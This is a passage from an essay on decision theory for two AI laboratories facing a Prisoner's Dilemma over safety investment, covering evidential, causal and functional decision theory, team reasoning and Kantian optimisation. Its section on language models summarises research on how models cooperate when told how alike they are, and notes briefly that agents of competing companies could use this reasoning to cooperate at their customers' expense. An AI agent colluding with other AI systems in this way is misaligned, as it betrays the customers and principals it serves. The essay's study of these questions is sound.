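Lewis removes this difference in steps. The prediction doesn't have to come before the choice, as long as the choice can't affect it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, provided the million depends on some process whose result could be used to predict the choice. One such process would be putting a replica of the agent in a replica of her situation and seeing what it does. The replica doesn't have to be a good one, and the easiest kind to find is another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner.

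The running example fits this pattern exactly. A laboratory that keeps its safety investment while its rival cuts gets −1. Cutting its own investment adds 2 to that payoff, which corresponds to the thousand. Having a rival that keeps its investment adds 4, which corresponds to the million.

### How alike the laboratories have to be

Let r be the chance that B makes the same choice as A, whichever choice A makes. If A keeps, it gets 3 with probability r and −1 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 3r − (1 − r) = 4r − 1. If A cuts, it gets 1 with probability r and 5 otherwise, so its expected payoff is r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r. Keeping is better if 4r − 1 > 5 − 4r, which means r > 0.75.

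| Chance that B matches A | Expected payoff from keeping | Expected payoff from cutting | Evidential verdict | Causal verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 3 | Cut | Cut |
| 75% | 2 | 2 | Either | Cut |
| 90% | 2.6 | 1.4 | Keep | Cut |
| 100% | 3 | 1 | Keep | Cut |

A causal theorist would calculate the expected payoffs differently, giving B the same probability of keeping whether A keeps or cuts. Cutting would then be better by 2, as before.

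The general threshold is (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P)). In Lewis's version, where the prizes are $1,000,000 and $1,000, the threshold is 50.05%, so a replica barely more reliable than chance is enough. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, gives an example where the larger prize is only $1,100, which raises the threshold to about 95.5%. Below the threshold, the two theories agree that the agent should defect.

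The threshold of 0.75 matches the earlier result that a laboratory able to influence its rival should keep only if doing so raises the rival's chance of keeping by more than 50 percentage points. When r is 0.75, B is 75% likely to keep if A keeps and 25% likely if A cuts, a difference of 50 points.

In the stag hunt where cutting alone yields 2, the evidential threshold is 0.6. An evidential theorist who thinks B is 70% likely to match A would therefore tell A to keep, without any separate forecast of what B will do. A causal theorist still needs that forecast and can't get it from the resemblance. A can expect B to be leaning the same way it is, but that supports whichever choice A is already leaning toward.

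Two laboratories can often make the same choice without A's choice being evidence about B's. Suppose each is 90% likely to cut, for unrelated reasons. They will match 82% of the time, but B is only 10% likely to keep even if A does, so the evidential theorist also recommends cutting. The philosopher J. Howard Sobel used cases like this in 1985 to argue that some Prisoner's Dilemmas between players who are almost certain to choose alike are not Newcomb problems. Badici accepts the examples but replies that Lewis had in mind players who reason alike, not just act alike. A therefore can't estimate r just from how often the two laboratories have agreed. It has to ask what B would probably be doing if A kept, including when keeping would be unusual for both.

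José Luis Bermúdez objected in 2013 that the two problems can't be the same. In his view, the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma face a Newcomb problem only if they are highly confident that they are alike. But then they can't take seriously the two outcomes in which they choose differently, so they are no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Badici answers that Lewis never required high confidence. In the running example, the two theories already disagree when r is 80%, which leaves a one in five chance of a mismatch. In any case, a game is a Prisoner's Dilemma because of the order of its payoffs, and that order doesn't change when some outcomes become unlikely.

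Bermúdez later added that a fellow prisoner makes their own choice, whereas Newcomb's predictor has no preferences and just responds to what the agent will do. Badici replies that the predictor can be seen as a player who prefers to be right. This is less convincing, since nothing in the puzzle requires the predictor to care about being right. But the difference between the prisoner and the predictor hardly matters to A, which has the same payoffs in both problems and can't affect the other side in either. Céspedes (2013) also defends Lewis against Bermúdez's original objection in *There are replicas and replicas*.

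### Good news and good effects

Lewis did more than anyone to connect the Prisoner's Dilemma with Newcomb's problem, but he thought that prisoners should defect however alike they are. He relied on the dominance argument. Whatever B had decided, a friend of A's who had seen the decision but couldn't reveal it would hope that A cut.

In some cases, though, following the evidence looks like a mistake. Suppose a gene makes people enjoy running and, separately, gives them weak hearts. Deciding not to run would be evidence that your heart is strong, but it wouldn't make your heart stronger. Someone who likes running but avoids it for this reason seems to be mistaking evidence of a strong heart for a cause of one.

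Evidential theorists can reply that people who know they enjoy running already have the bad news, so they learn nothing more by going for a run. But this reply may also undercut the evidential argument in A's case. If A already knows which way it is leaning, and B resembles it only in those leanings, A learns nothing more about B from its own final decision. Ellery Eells argued in 1982 that even an evidential theorist should take both boxes, a position that Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, describe as unorthodox. The reply is weaker when B is a close replica of A, because a replica that shares A's reasoning to the end also shares whatever tips the decision.

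The best case for cooperating starts with close replicas. Leslie, in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, imagines a deterministic and perfectly symmetrical universe in which his mirror-image double throws a stone whenever he does. He doesn't cause the double's throw, but he can ensure it by throwing a stone himself. Leslie calls this "quasi-causation" and argues that it is just as good as causation for getting things done. On his view, the dominance argument goes wrong by treating the two choices as disconnected. If you had watched a replica copy your every gesture for hours, it would be strange to confess in the hope that it was about to stop copying you.

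Leslie's argument depends on the claim that if he threw a stone, his double would throw one too. In a deterministic universe, he could have acted differently only if the past or the laws of nature had been different. If we imagine a different past and keep the symmetry, the double throws too. Causal theorists hold fixed whatever the choice can't affect, including the state of the double. On their reading, the double does what it was already going to do. The example makes cooperation with a perfect copy look sensible, but anyone who starts from the causal reading can resist that conclusion.

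Leslie extends the argument to replicas that sometimes choose differently, and says he could have good reason to cooperate even if the error rate were 35% or 49%. This holds at those rates only because his larger prize is a thousand times the smaller one. In the running example, by contrast, if B failed to match A 35% of the time, A could expect 1.6 from keeping and 2.4 from cutting.

### Why aren't you rich?

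People who take one box usually leave with a million dollars, and people who take both usually leave with a thousand. Evidential theorists therefore ask causal theorists why they aren't rich if they are so rational. The same question arises for the laboratories. If many pairs of laboratories make the same choice 90% of the time, whichever option each chooses, those that keep their safety investment get an average payoff of 2.6 and those that cut it get 1.4.

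Spencer and Wells reply that one group is luckier than the other in the situation it faces. People who take one box almost always choose in a room containing more than a million dollars, while people who take both almost always choose in a room containing a thousand, and they take all of it. Likewise, 90% of the laboratories that keep face a rival that also keeps, so they are choosing between 3 and 5, while 90% of those that cut face a rival that also cuts, so they are choosing between −1 and 1. On this view, the laboratories that keep do better because their rivals are more likely to keep, and they would have done better still by cutting.

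An evidential theorist may answer that laboratories that cooperate have better rivals because of the kind of laboratory they are. That is a good reason to want to be that kind of laboratory, but A's present choice won't change what kind of rival it has. The reply that cooperators are just luckier in their rivals is much weaker when one person sets the policy for both sides. If a company supplies the same AI agent to two competing laboratories, the agent's design causes the choices made on both sides. Even a causal theorist would then advise the company to build an agent that cooperates with its own copies, if the company wants both customers to do well.

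### A dominated option that is worth choosing

Spencer and Wells believe that taking both boxes is right, but they reject the principle that usually supports it. According to that principle, it is never rational to choose an option if another would be better in every possible state of the world that the agent can't affect.

Their counterexample has a white button and a black button, each connected to a box of the same color. One box contains $100 and the other nothing. The agent presses one button and gets the contents of its box, plus $5 if she uses her right hand. A predictor has tried to put the $100 in the box she won't choose. It predicts right-handed presses with 90% accuracy, but left-handed presses no better than chance.

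Whichever box contains the money, pressing a given button with the right hand pays $5 more than pressing it with the left, so right-handed presses causally dominate left-handed ones. But an agent can expect only $15 if she uses her right hand (a 10% chance of $100, plus $5), and $50 if she uses her left. Spencer and Wells conclude that she should use her left hand. The difference in winnings can't be due to unequal luck, because everyone chooses in a room that contains exactly $105.

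They explain the example by what the agent can know about her options. In the button case, she can't decide to press with her right hand and still believe that this is her best option, because choosing it gives her reason to think the money is in the other box. They argue that an agent must choose an option if she can know that it will in fact turn out best, and would still know this after learning that she was going to choose it. Taking both boxes meets this condition, because she knows she will get $1,000 more than she would have got from the opaque box alone, even though she doesn't know the total.

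Cutting safety investment passes the test too. A knows that cutting will leave it 2 better off than keeping would have, and it still knows this after learning that it will cut. The counterexample therefore doesn't undermine the dominance argument in the running example. Spencer and Wells find no case in which an ideally rational agent should reject an option that causally dominates all the others, and when there are only two options, a dominant option always meets that condition.

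Anyone who resists this argument has to deny that the best option is the one that would in fact turn out best. Arif Ahmed, who favors taking one box, suggested an alternative to Spencer and Wells. He would rank the options by what the agent would expect from each if she knew everything that her choice isn't evidence about.

They reply with another example, in which one of two boxes contains $100, an envelope contains $40, and a predictor usually leaves empty whichever box the agent picks. If the $100 is in the first box, that box is surely the best thing to take, even if the agent can't know that. But Ahmed's proposal implies that the envelope is the best thing to take, which is strange, though a committed evidential theorist could accept it.

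### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in the 1980s that players who are rational, and know that the others are too, should cooperate. If a symmetrical problem has one rational answer, every rational player will find it, so all of them will choose alike. They should therefore compare only the outcomes in which everyone makes the same choice and pick the better one. He called this superrationality. For the two laboratories, it removes the two cells where only one cuts, leaving a choice between 3 and 1. (Kantian optimisation and team reasoning can also favor mutual keeping, but neither relies on a correlation between the players.)

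Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, discusses a similar argument, the "mirror principle", and finds it too hasty. We can know that two players in the same situation will act alike without knowing how they will act. If cutting is rational, both will cut, and the principle still holds.

Hofstadter tested his idea in 1983 by asking twenty friends to choose once, by post, whether to cooperate or defect. Each friend's choice was played against those of the other nineteen, with payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0 in place of the running example's 5, 3, 1 and −1. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. If all had cooperated, each would have earned $57. Two friends picked at random would have made the same choice 56% of the time, but with these payoffs the rate must exceed 71% for cooperating to have the higher expected payoff.

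Superrationality therefore offers little guidance to players who are only partly alike. If B is 80% likely to match A, A still has to weigh the outcomes in which they choose differently. A laboratory that ignores those outcomes will get −1 whenever its rival reasons differently. Real twins aren't a clear exception, because although they cooperate more than strangers do, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no suggestion that they do so because they expect to choose alike.

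### Functional decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory as an alternative to the causal and evidential views. An agent following it treats its decision as the output of a procedure and chooses the output that would have the best results if produced everywhere that procedure runs. If A and B run the same procedure, it gives both the same output, so A should keep. If Newcomb's predictor runs a copy of the agent's procedure, the agent should take only the opaque box.

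Functional decision theorists revise the premise that A's choice has no effect on B's. They agree that nothing A does physically affects B, but hold that the output of the procedure A and B share determines both choices. Their view is narrower than the evidential one because it excludes correlations that have some other source. For example, the runner with the weak heart should go running, since her decision procedure didn't give her the gene.

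Suppose the laboratories might not share a procedure, and let q be the probability that B runs A's procedure. If B runs a different one, suppose it keeps with a probability that doesn't depend on A's choice. Keeping raises A's payoff by 2 if the procedure is shared (3 instead of 1) and lowers it by 2 if it isn't, so A should keep if q is above a half. This agrees with the threshold of 0.75 for r, because if q is a half and an unrelated B is equally likely to keep or cut, the two match 75% of the time.

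Deciding what counts as the same procedure is the hard part. Two copies of an AI model with different instructions share most of their computation but may differ in the part that determines this choice. Two companies with similar managers may share even less. There is no agreed method for working out what else would be different if a procedure had given a different output, so q can be little more than a guess. *Math for AI safety* (2026) shows that programs can also cooperate by reading each other's code, even if they aren't copies.

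### Dependency equilibria

Spohn wanted to show that players could rationally cooperate even if their situations weren't symmetrical. In a dependency equilibrium, the players' choices can be correlated in any way. Each player calculates the expected payoff of an option from what the other would probably be doing if the player took that option, and every option a player might take must have the highest expected payoff. In a Nash or correlated equilibrium, by contrast, a player who considers switching keeps the same beliefs about the other.

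In the running example, mutual keeping is a dependency equilibrium if, given that either laboratory cuts, the other is at least 50% likely to cut too. In other equilibria, each laboratory might keep or cut. For example, suppose there is a 3/8 chance that both keep, a 3/8 chance that both cut, and a 1/8 chance of each outcome in which only one cuts. B then matches A's choice 75% of the time, whichever option A takes, so A expects a payoff of 2 from either option and has no reason to prefer one.

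Spohn admits that dependency equilibria can look like "causal nonsense", because each choice seems to depend on the other. He had the idea 24 years before the paper appeared and put it aside for that reason. He answers that a common cause could shape both players' decisions and so correlate them. Players would then be free to maintain what he calls their entanglement and cooperate, or to break it and defect. But if only A broke the entanglement, it would do better still, with a payoff of 5. To rule this out, A has to treat its own temptation as evidence that B is giving in too, and causal theorists say such evidence is irrelevant.

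Accepting Spohn's approach doesn't settle which choice to make. Every Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium, so mutual cutting qualifies alongside mutual keeping. The laboratories would still have to coordinate on one of them, much as in a stag hunt. If one laboratory's keeping raises the other's probability of keeping by less than a half, only mutual cutting remains.

### Language models told how alike they are

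AI agents often have close replicas, which people rarely do, because many agents run on the same underlying model. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma and a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the other player was. They sampled each decision ten times. The models included GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 but not the strongest models of the time.

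When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the models defected at a similarity score of 0%, cooperated more as the score rose, and always cooperated above a threshold somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, while GPT-4o chose more or less at random. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a cooperation rate of 70% at a score of 80%, then fell back to zero. That drop may not mean much, since it came from only ten samples and one wording, and it disappeared when the prompt named a test as the source of the score.

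In their written reasoning, the models often argued that a similar player would reach the same conclusion. They almost always cited their own payoff and rarely expressed concern for the total payoff, which suggests that most of them weren't cooperating out of kindness. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker that it couldn't influence, as a causal decision theorist would.

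Some models took the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. Most of these assumed that the other player would otherwise defect, which makes keeping the better choice in the running example at any score above 50%. A few assumed that it would otherwise do the opposite of whatever they did, which gives the threshold of 75%. A score of 60% could therefore support either choice, depending on which assumption a model makes.

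Kundu and colleagues also told the models which test the score supposedly came from. Whether the test was related to strategic choice made little difference. When the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B identified it as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%.

The choice of test mattered much more when the researchers calculated real similarity scores for five of the models. Scores based on answers to moral dilemmas or personality questions were high, and the models mostly cooperated. Scores based on very hard exam questions were low, and the same models almost always defected. When the models instead read each other's exam answers and reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they gave much higher scores, and their average payoff in the game rose from 1.02 to 1.62. The higher payoff doesn't mean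 their judgments were accurate. Agreement about moral dilemmas is weak evidence that two models will choose alike in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and an agent that cooperates because of it can be exploited by anyone who can fake a score.

More capable models may be more inclined to reason this way. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favorably. They also cite work by Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026), in which cooperation depended on whether a model expected the other player to share its reasoning, and not on whether the two were the same model. If similarity should affect the choice at all, the relevant similarity is in how the agents reason. But agents working for competing companies could also use this reasoning to cooperate at their customers' expense.

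## Asking what we should do

Suppose laboratories A and B must each adopt either a thorough or a basic testing standard. They can pool their results only if they adopt the same standard, and both would rather pool thorough results.

| | B picks thorough | B picks basic |
|---|---|---|
| **A picks thorough** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A picks basic** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a Hi-Lo game. It seems obvious that both should pick the thorough standard, and people have no trouble with such games. *Theories of Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden 2007) mentions an experiment in which 56 Dutch students played two Hi-Lo games for money. The better match paid ten times as much as the worse one in the first game and a ninth more in the second. In each game, 54 students chose the better option.

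Yet best-reply reasoning doesn't lead to this choice. A should pick the thorough standard if it thinks B is more than 25% likely to do so, and B is in the same position. If all A knows is that B is rational, A can conclude only that B will pick whatever it expects A to pick. If each expects the other to pick the basic standard, each has reason to pick it too, just as with the thorough standard. This difficulty remains even though a mismatch gives A 0 whichever standard it picks, so it can't be put down to the risk of cooperating alone, as it could be in a stag hunt.

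Gold and Colman's *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (2018) considers the obvious ways to justify choosing the thorough standard. If A assumes that B is equally likely to pick either standard, the thorough one has an expected payoff of 1.5 and the basic one 0.5. But if this reasoning were sound, B could follow it too and would certainly pick the thorough standard, which contradicts A's assumption. The better outcome stands out, but A still needs a reason to do its part in bringing it about. Concern for B doesn't help either, because the two payoffs are equal in every cell and the table stays the same however much weight A gives to B's payoff.

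### Reasoning as a member of a team

The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed an alternative called team reasoning. An agent who reasons this way asks "What should we do?" before asking what to do itself. For laboratory A, the steps are:

1. A identifies with the pair, which means that it thinks of the two laboratories as a single agent with a single aim.
2. It ranks the four combinations of choices by how well they serve that aim.
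3. It finds the best combination, in which both pick the thorough standard.
4. It does its own part by picking the thorough standard.

In the simplest version, Gold and Sugden assume common knowledge that both members identify with the pair, that both want to achieve its aim, and that one particular combination of choices achieves it best. A then concludes "I should pick the thorough standard" without adding "if B does", so A's conclusion doesn't depend on first predicting what B expects A to do. A can also be confident that B will do its part, since B can reason the same way. Ordinary individual reasoning is the special case of a team with one member.

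Team reasoning requires a single best combination of actions. Two drivers who reason as a team can't work out from the payoffs whether to keep left or right, because matching on either side is equally good.

### Taking a dominated option

In the original Prisoner's Dilemma, the average payoff is 3 if both laboratories keep their safety investment, 2 if only one does, and 1 if neither does. If the pair aims to raise that average, the best combination is for both to keep their investment, and each should therefore keep its own.

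This step is more contested than the one in Hi-Lo, where doing one's part is also the best reply to a partner who does the same. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A gives up 2 by doing its part, even if it is sure that B will do the same.

Ken Binmore, who holds that payoffs simply record choices, thinks that anyone who concludes that cooperation is rational here has given "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". Gold and Sugden reply that the payoffs in the table show what each laboratory wants to achieve if it sees itself as a separate agent. They agree that cutting is the only rational choice for such a laboratory. A laboratory that sees itself as part of a pair has a different aim, so different numbers measure its success.

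On this account, a team reasoner can accept all four premises of the dominance argument. Cutting is best for A, but mutual cutting is not best for the two of them. Individual and team reasoning rest on different assumptions about who is acting, and A can't make both assumptions at once.

Bacharach compared the Prisoner's Dilemma to the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. A laboratory that compares mutual keeping with mutual cutting sees a shared interest, while one that looks at the other two cells sees a partner that could double-cross it. He therefore expected the game to prompt team reasoning less reliably than Hi-Lo does.

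### When the other laboratory may not be on the team

Bacharach also considered agents who don't know whether their partner is a team reasoner. Suppose each laboratory independently has a probability w of reasoning as a member of the pair, and otherwise cuts its safety investment. A laboratory that reasons as a member knows w, works out which instruction to members would give the pair the best expected result, and follows it.

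Suppose first that the aim is to maximize the average payoff. If members keep, both laboratories keep with probability w², exactly one does with probability 2w(1 − w), and neither does with probability (1 − w)². The expected average is then 3w² + 4w(1 − w) + (1 − w)² = 1 + 2w. If members cut, the average is 1, so members should keep whenever w is positive.

Now suppose the aim is to maximize the expected payoff of the worse-off laboratory. That laboratory gets −1 when only one keeps, so the expected payoff from telling members to keep is 3w² − 2w(1 − w) + (1 − w)², or 6w² − 4w + 1. This exceeds 1 only if w is above 2/3.

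| Probability w that a laboratory is a team member | Expected average payoff if members keep | Expected payoff of the worse-off laboratory if members keep |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.5 |
| 67% | 2.33 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.8 | 2.26 |
| *Any, if members cut* | *1* | *1* |

A laboratory that already knows it is a member would put the threshold for the second aim at 1/2 if it ignored the cases in which it isn't one. Bacharach's threshold is higher because the same instruction also has to work for the pair when only the other laboratory is a member.

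When w is 10% and the aim is the average payoff, a laboratory that keeps can expect −0.6 for itself, but it could have had 1.4 by cutting. This didn't trouble Bacharach. He thought identifying with a group could explain why members of nationalist movements are ready to die for the cause, according to *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation* (Gold, 2014).

Sugden objects that the point of team reasoning is mutual advantage, so nobody should end up worse off because of it. On his version, A keeps only if it has reason to believe that B also identifies with the pair and will act on the same kind of reasoning. Gold and Sugden compare this to ratifying a treaty that comes into force only when enough countries have ratified it. Sugden later measured advantage against the payoff each agent could guarantee by itself, which in the running example is 1, from cutting. This rules out any plan that leaves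 A with −1. But it also means team reasoners may settle for less than the best outcome. Gold and Colman note that this later theory even allows both players to choose the worse option in Hi-Lo.

Only some versions of team reasoning free A from having to forecast B's choice. If A aims to maximize the average payoff, it can keep without knowing anything about B, but B can then exploit it. If A adopts Sugden's safeguard, or aims to maximize the worst-off laboratory's payoff, it is protected but needs to know how likely B is to join in.

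### Kantian optimisation

In *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism* (Roemer, 2019), the economist John Roemer has each player ask, "What's the strategy I'd like both of us to play?" He calls this Kantian optimisation, after Immanuel Kant's principle that one should act only in ways one could will everyone to act. If V(x, y) is a player's payoff when it does x and the other does y, a Kantian chooses the x that maximises V(x, x). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A compares the 3 it gets if both players keep with the 1 it gets if neither does, so it keeps.

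A Kantian reaches mutual keeping because it compares only outcomes in which everyone does the same thing. This reasoning resembles Hofstadter's superrationality, but a Kantian doesn't infer B's choice from its own. It also differs from team reasoning, because a Kantian considers only its own payoff.

The difference matters when the best combination requires the laboratories to act differently. Suppose cutting alone paid 9 instead of 5. The game would still be a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the average payoff would now be 4 when exactly one laboratory cut, compared with 3 when both kept. A team that cared about the average would want just one laboratory to cut, though it would need a way to decide which. A Kantian can't consider that plan but can consider having both laboratories randomise. If each keeps with probability p, each has an expected payoff of 3p² + 8p(1 − p) + (1 − p)². The highest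 value is 3.25, when p is 75%. *A theory of cooperation with an application to market socialism* (Roemer, 2017) gives the general formula. With the original payoffs, randomising doesn't help, and a Kantian keeps for certain.

It isn't always clear what counts as doing the same thing. Gold (2020), in a review of Roemer's book *How We Cooperate*, recalls David Lewis's example of a telephone call that is cut off. If both people follow the rule "ring back", both get an engaged tone, whereas "ring back if you made the original call" is a good rule for both to follow. Similarly, two laboratories might ask whether both should spend the same amount on safety or the same share of their budgets. Roemer's results for whole economies depend on such choices. If people share output in proportion to their effort, asking whether everyone should work 10% more leads to an efficient outcome. If they share it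 equally, they need to ask instead whether everyone should work, say, two hours more.

Kantians can also be exploited. Suppose each of two laboratories contributes to shared safety research, gains 1 from every unit that either contributes, and loses x²/2 by contributing x units. A self-interested laboratory contributes 1 unit whatever the other does, and two such laboratories get 1.5 each. If both contributed 2 units, they would get 2 each. Suppose a Kantian laboratory chooses its contribution so that it would not want both contributions scaled up or down by the same factor. Against a self-interested rival, it contributes about 1.62 units and gets 1.31, while its rival gets 2.12.

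*Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) shows that the Kantian can avoid this in games of this kind by scaling only the part of each contribution that exceeds the self-interested level. The self-interested rival contributes nothing above that level, so scaling leaves its contribution unchanged. The Kantian gains nothing by giving extra alone, so it also contributes 1 unit and both get 1.5. Two Kantians can still reach 2 each.

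This protects the Kantian only because its contribution now depends on what its rival does, so it has to know or predict the rival's action. Some of the coordination problem also returns, because two Kantians who both contribute nothing extra pass the test too. Sloev and Lianos simply assume that the pair will settle on the better outcome.

Roemer accepts the Nash equilibrium as the rational solution in a truly one-off game, and doesn't claim that asking the Kantian question is rational there. He thinks the question makes sense once past experience or a shared culture has given people grounds for trust. He also thinks many people are "conditional Kantians" who will recycle, for instance, only if they see enough others doing so. If A and B have no such grounds for trust, Roemer's theory gives A no argument against cutting.

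### Whether the view merely changes the payoffs

Team reasoning is more than ordinary game theory with a new payoff for A, such as the average for the pair. Hi-Lo is a good example, because goodwill doesn't change the payoffs there.

Gold and Sugden argue that some Prisoner's Dilemmas have the same feature. In their example, each player gets 8 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 0, for an average of 5. Two individuals who each cared only about the average would still be unsure what to do, because each would do best by matching the other. To settle on cooperation, they would also have to think of themselves as a team.

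The suspicion is justified, however, for the running example's payoffs. Keeping becomes dominant for A once it gives B's payoff more than half the weight of its own. An individual that cared only about the average would weigh both payoffs equally, so it would keep without needing to think of itself as part of a team. Gold and Colman overlook this possibility when they say that giving equal weight to both players turns a standard Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, into a Hi-Lo game. The average in that game is 2.5 when only one player cooperates, so cooperating is dominant there too.

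If A and B instead aim to maximize the payoff of the worse-off laboratory, each values mutual keeping at 3, mutual cutting at 1 and a mismatch at −1. Neither option dominates, so team reasoning does add something beyond the change in payoffs.

### Which group, and which aim

The four steps begin with a group but give no rule for choosing it. In Deadlock, where both laboratories prefer mutual cutting, a team of just those two would cut, but a team that included the public might well keep. Two laboratories that think of themselves as a team might also agree to fix prices. Or A might identify with the other laboratories in its own country and try to beat B.

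Choosing the aim raises a similar problem. *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) objects that team reasoning is too permissive, because someone can construct a team aim to justify any Pareto-optimal combination, meaning one that allows no Pareto improvement. In the running example, a team that gave B's payoff more than twice the weight of A's would want A to keep and B to cut.

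A defender can require the aim to treat the members alike, which is reasonable for two laboratories in the same position. That excludes the lopsided plan but still allows the team to maximize either the average payoff or the worst-off member's payoff, and these aims lead to different plans when w is below 2/3. A fair aim also doesn't always pick out one combination. In the game of Chicken described earlier, the average payoff is 3 whether both laboratories keep or only one does, so a team that maximizes the average has no unique best plan.

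### Whether anyone has to join

If A identifies with the pair, it has a reason to do its part. It is harder to show that A would be irrational not to identify with the pair.

The philosopher Susan Hurley thought that a theory of rational choice should specify which group, if any, people should act as part of. She pointed out that individuals can see that a group would bring about outcomes they prefer to any they could bring about alone. A prefers mutual keeping to mutual cutting, but A's joining the team doesn't make B join, so if A judges team reasoning by its own payoff, the dominance argument applies again.

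Gold and Colman have a more general objection. The theory of rational choice used in games takes an agent's aims as given and identifies the best way to achieve them. To decide whether A should join the team, we have to use someone's aims. Using A's aims assumes that A is the agent, while using the pair's aims assumes that the team already exists. They conclude that this kind of rationality probably can't require anyone to identify with a group.

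They also doubt that rationality requires anyone to put the individual first. A person makes each choice at a particular moment, and what they want then may conflict with what they will want later. Few people conclude that rationality requires favoring present wants just because people choose in the present. By the same reasoning, individuals don't take priority over groups just because individuals do the choosing. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks team reasoning is irrational, but it doesn't give A a reason to join.

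The philosopher David Gauthier argues that rational agents should aim for outcomes that achieve all possible mutual gains, because they could all agree to that principle. According to Gold and Colman, he recognises that he has no argument that this is part of instrumental rationality. A moral theory could fill the gap, as Donald Regan's co-operative utilitarianism tries to do, but the requirement would then be a moral one.

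Without such a requirement, people may simply find themselves identifying with a group, or they may choose to. Bacharach describes group identification as a psychological process prompted by noticing a common interest, while Sugden treats it as a decision. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert emphasises public commitments, which can begin with something as simple as an invitation to dance.

Gold distinguishes between noticing a consideration, treating it as relevant to one's choice, and acting on it. Shoppers can notice where an orange comes from without caring, though in the 1980s many cared whether it came from South Africa. Similarly, A's managers could see what would be best for the two laboratories without treating it as a reason to keep. They might be selfish, but they wouldn't have reasoned incorrectly.

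### Telling team reasoning apart from its rivals

Choices in Hi-Lo are weak evidence for team reasoning, because nearly every theory predicts them. Gold and Colman discuss several rival theories. In cognitive hierarchy theory, some players choose at random or pick whichever option stands out, others give the best reply to those players, and so on. In strong Stackelberg reasoning, players act as if their partner will anticipate their choice and reply to it. In social projection, players expect others to choose as they do. The table shows what each theory implies for someone playing Hi-Lo, the stag hunt in which cutting alone pays 2, or the original Prisoner's Dilemma.

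| Way of reasoning | Hi-Lo | Stag hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team reasoning, if members are common enough | Better option | Keep | Keep |
| Best reply to a random partner | Better option | Cut | Cut |
| Strong Stackelberg reasoning | Better option | Keep | Cut |
| Social projection, if strong enough | Better option | Keep | Keep |

Researchers have mostly tried to distinguish the theories using games in which players win by choosing the same label. For example, two people might have to pick the same city from a list of three famous holiday resorts and one industrial port. A player who tries to guess which city people like best will pick a resort, while one who asks which rule would work best if both followed it may pick the port, because it is the only port on the list.

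Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, used one-off coordination games to compare team reasoning with cognitive hierarchy theory. One of their two experiments strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. People may well use both, depending on the setting. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, designed games in which team reasoners would choose differently from people giving the best reply to a partner who chooses at random. The results didn't fit the random-partner explanation. *Testing team reasoning* (2022) found that people's identification with their group was related to how they coordinated, as the theory predicts. But some other factor might both help people coordinate and make them feel part of a group.

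The theory could explain a result from Charness's stag hunt, described earlier. Students chose the option corresponding to keeping 40% of the time, well below the 2/3 at which keeping becomes an individual's best reply. A team that cares about the average has a lower threshold. If non-members cut, telling members to keep yields 3w² − w + 1, which is more than the 1 from mutual cutting when w is above 1/3, so a rate of 40% is high enough for team members to keep. But the students may simply have overestimated how likely the others were to keep.

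The Prisoner's Dilemmas run by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini fit Sugden's version of team reasoning better than Bacharach's, if Bacharach's team members aim for the highest average payoff. The average payoff in these games was $2 if both players defected and $4 if only one did, so a team member who cared about the average should have cooperated even when expecting the other player to defect. Yet of the participants who expected almost everyone else to defect, hardly any cooperated. Sugden's team reasoners would also defect without assurance that others would do their part. But people who don't think in terms of "we" may rarely expect anyone else to, in which case the low rate of cooperation shows only that few of these participants were team reasoners.

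## Changing the game by repetition, agreement or commitment

Evidential decision theory, Kantian optimisation and team reasoning all offer reasons to keep safety investment in the original game. A laboratory can reject all three, accept that cutting investment is its best option in that game, and still end up keeping it, because it may be able to change the game. People often confuse these two routes because both lead to both laboratories keeping their investment. But a laboratory that signs an enforceable contract to keep investing changes its own payoffs so that the dominance argument favours keeping, without showing that the argument was mistaken in the original game.

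Some measures change the payoffs, while others change only what the laboratories believe about each other. Changing beliefs can be enough to produce cooperation in a stag hunt, but not in the original Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Playing again next year

Suppose the two laboratories make the same choice every year, and each learns at the end of the year what the other did. Both follow permanent retaliation, keeping until someone cuts and then cutting forever. Let δ be the weight a laboratory gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's, which reflects both its patience and the chance that there will be a next year. A laboratory that thinks the race is 80% likely to continue, and would then value next year's payoff at 90% of this year's, has a δ of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

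If A always keeps, it gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). If it cuts now, it gets 5 this year and 1 in every later year, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

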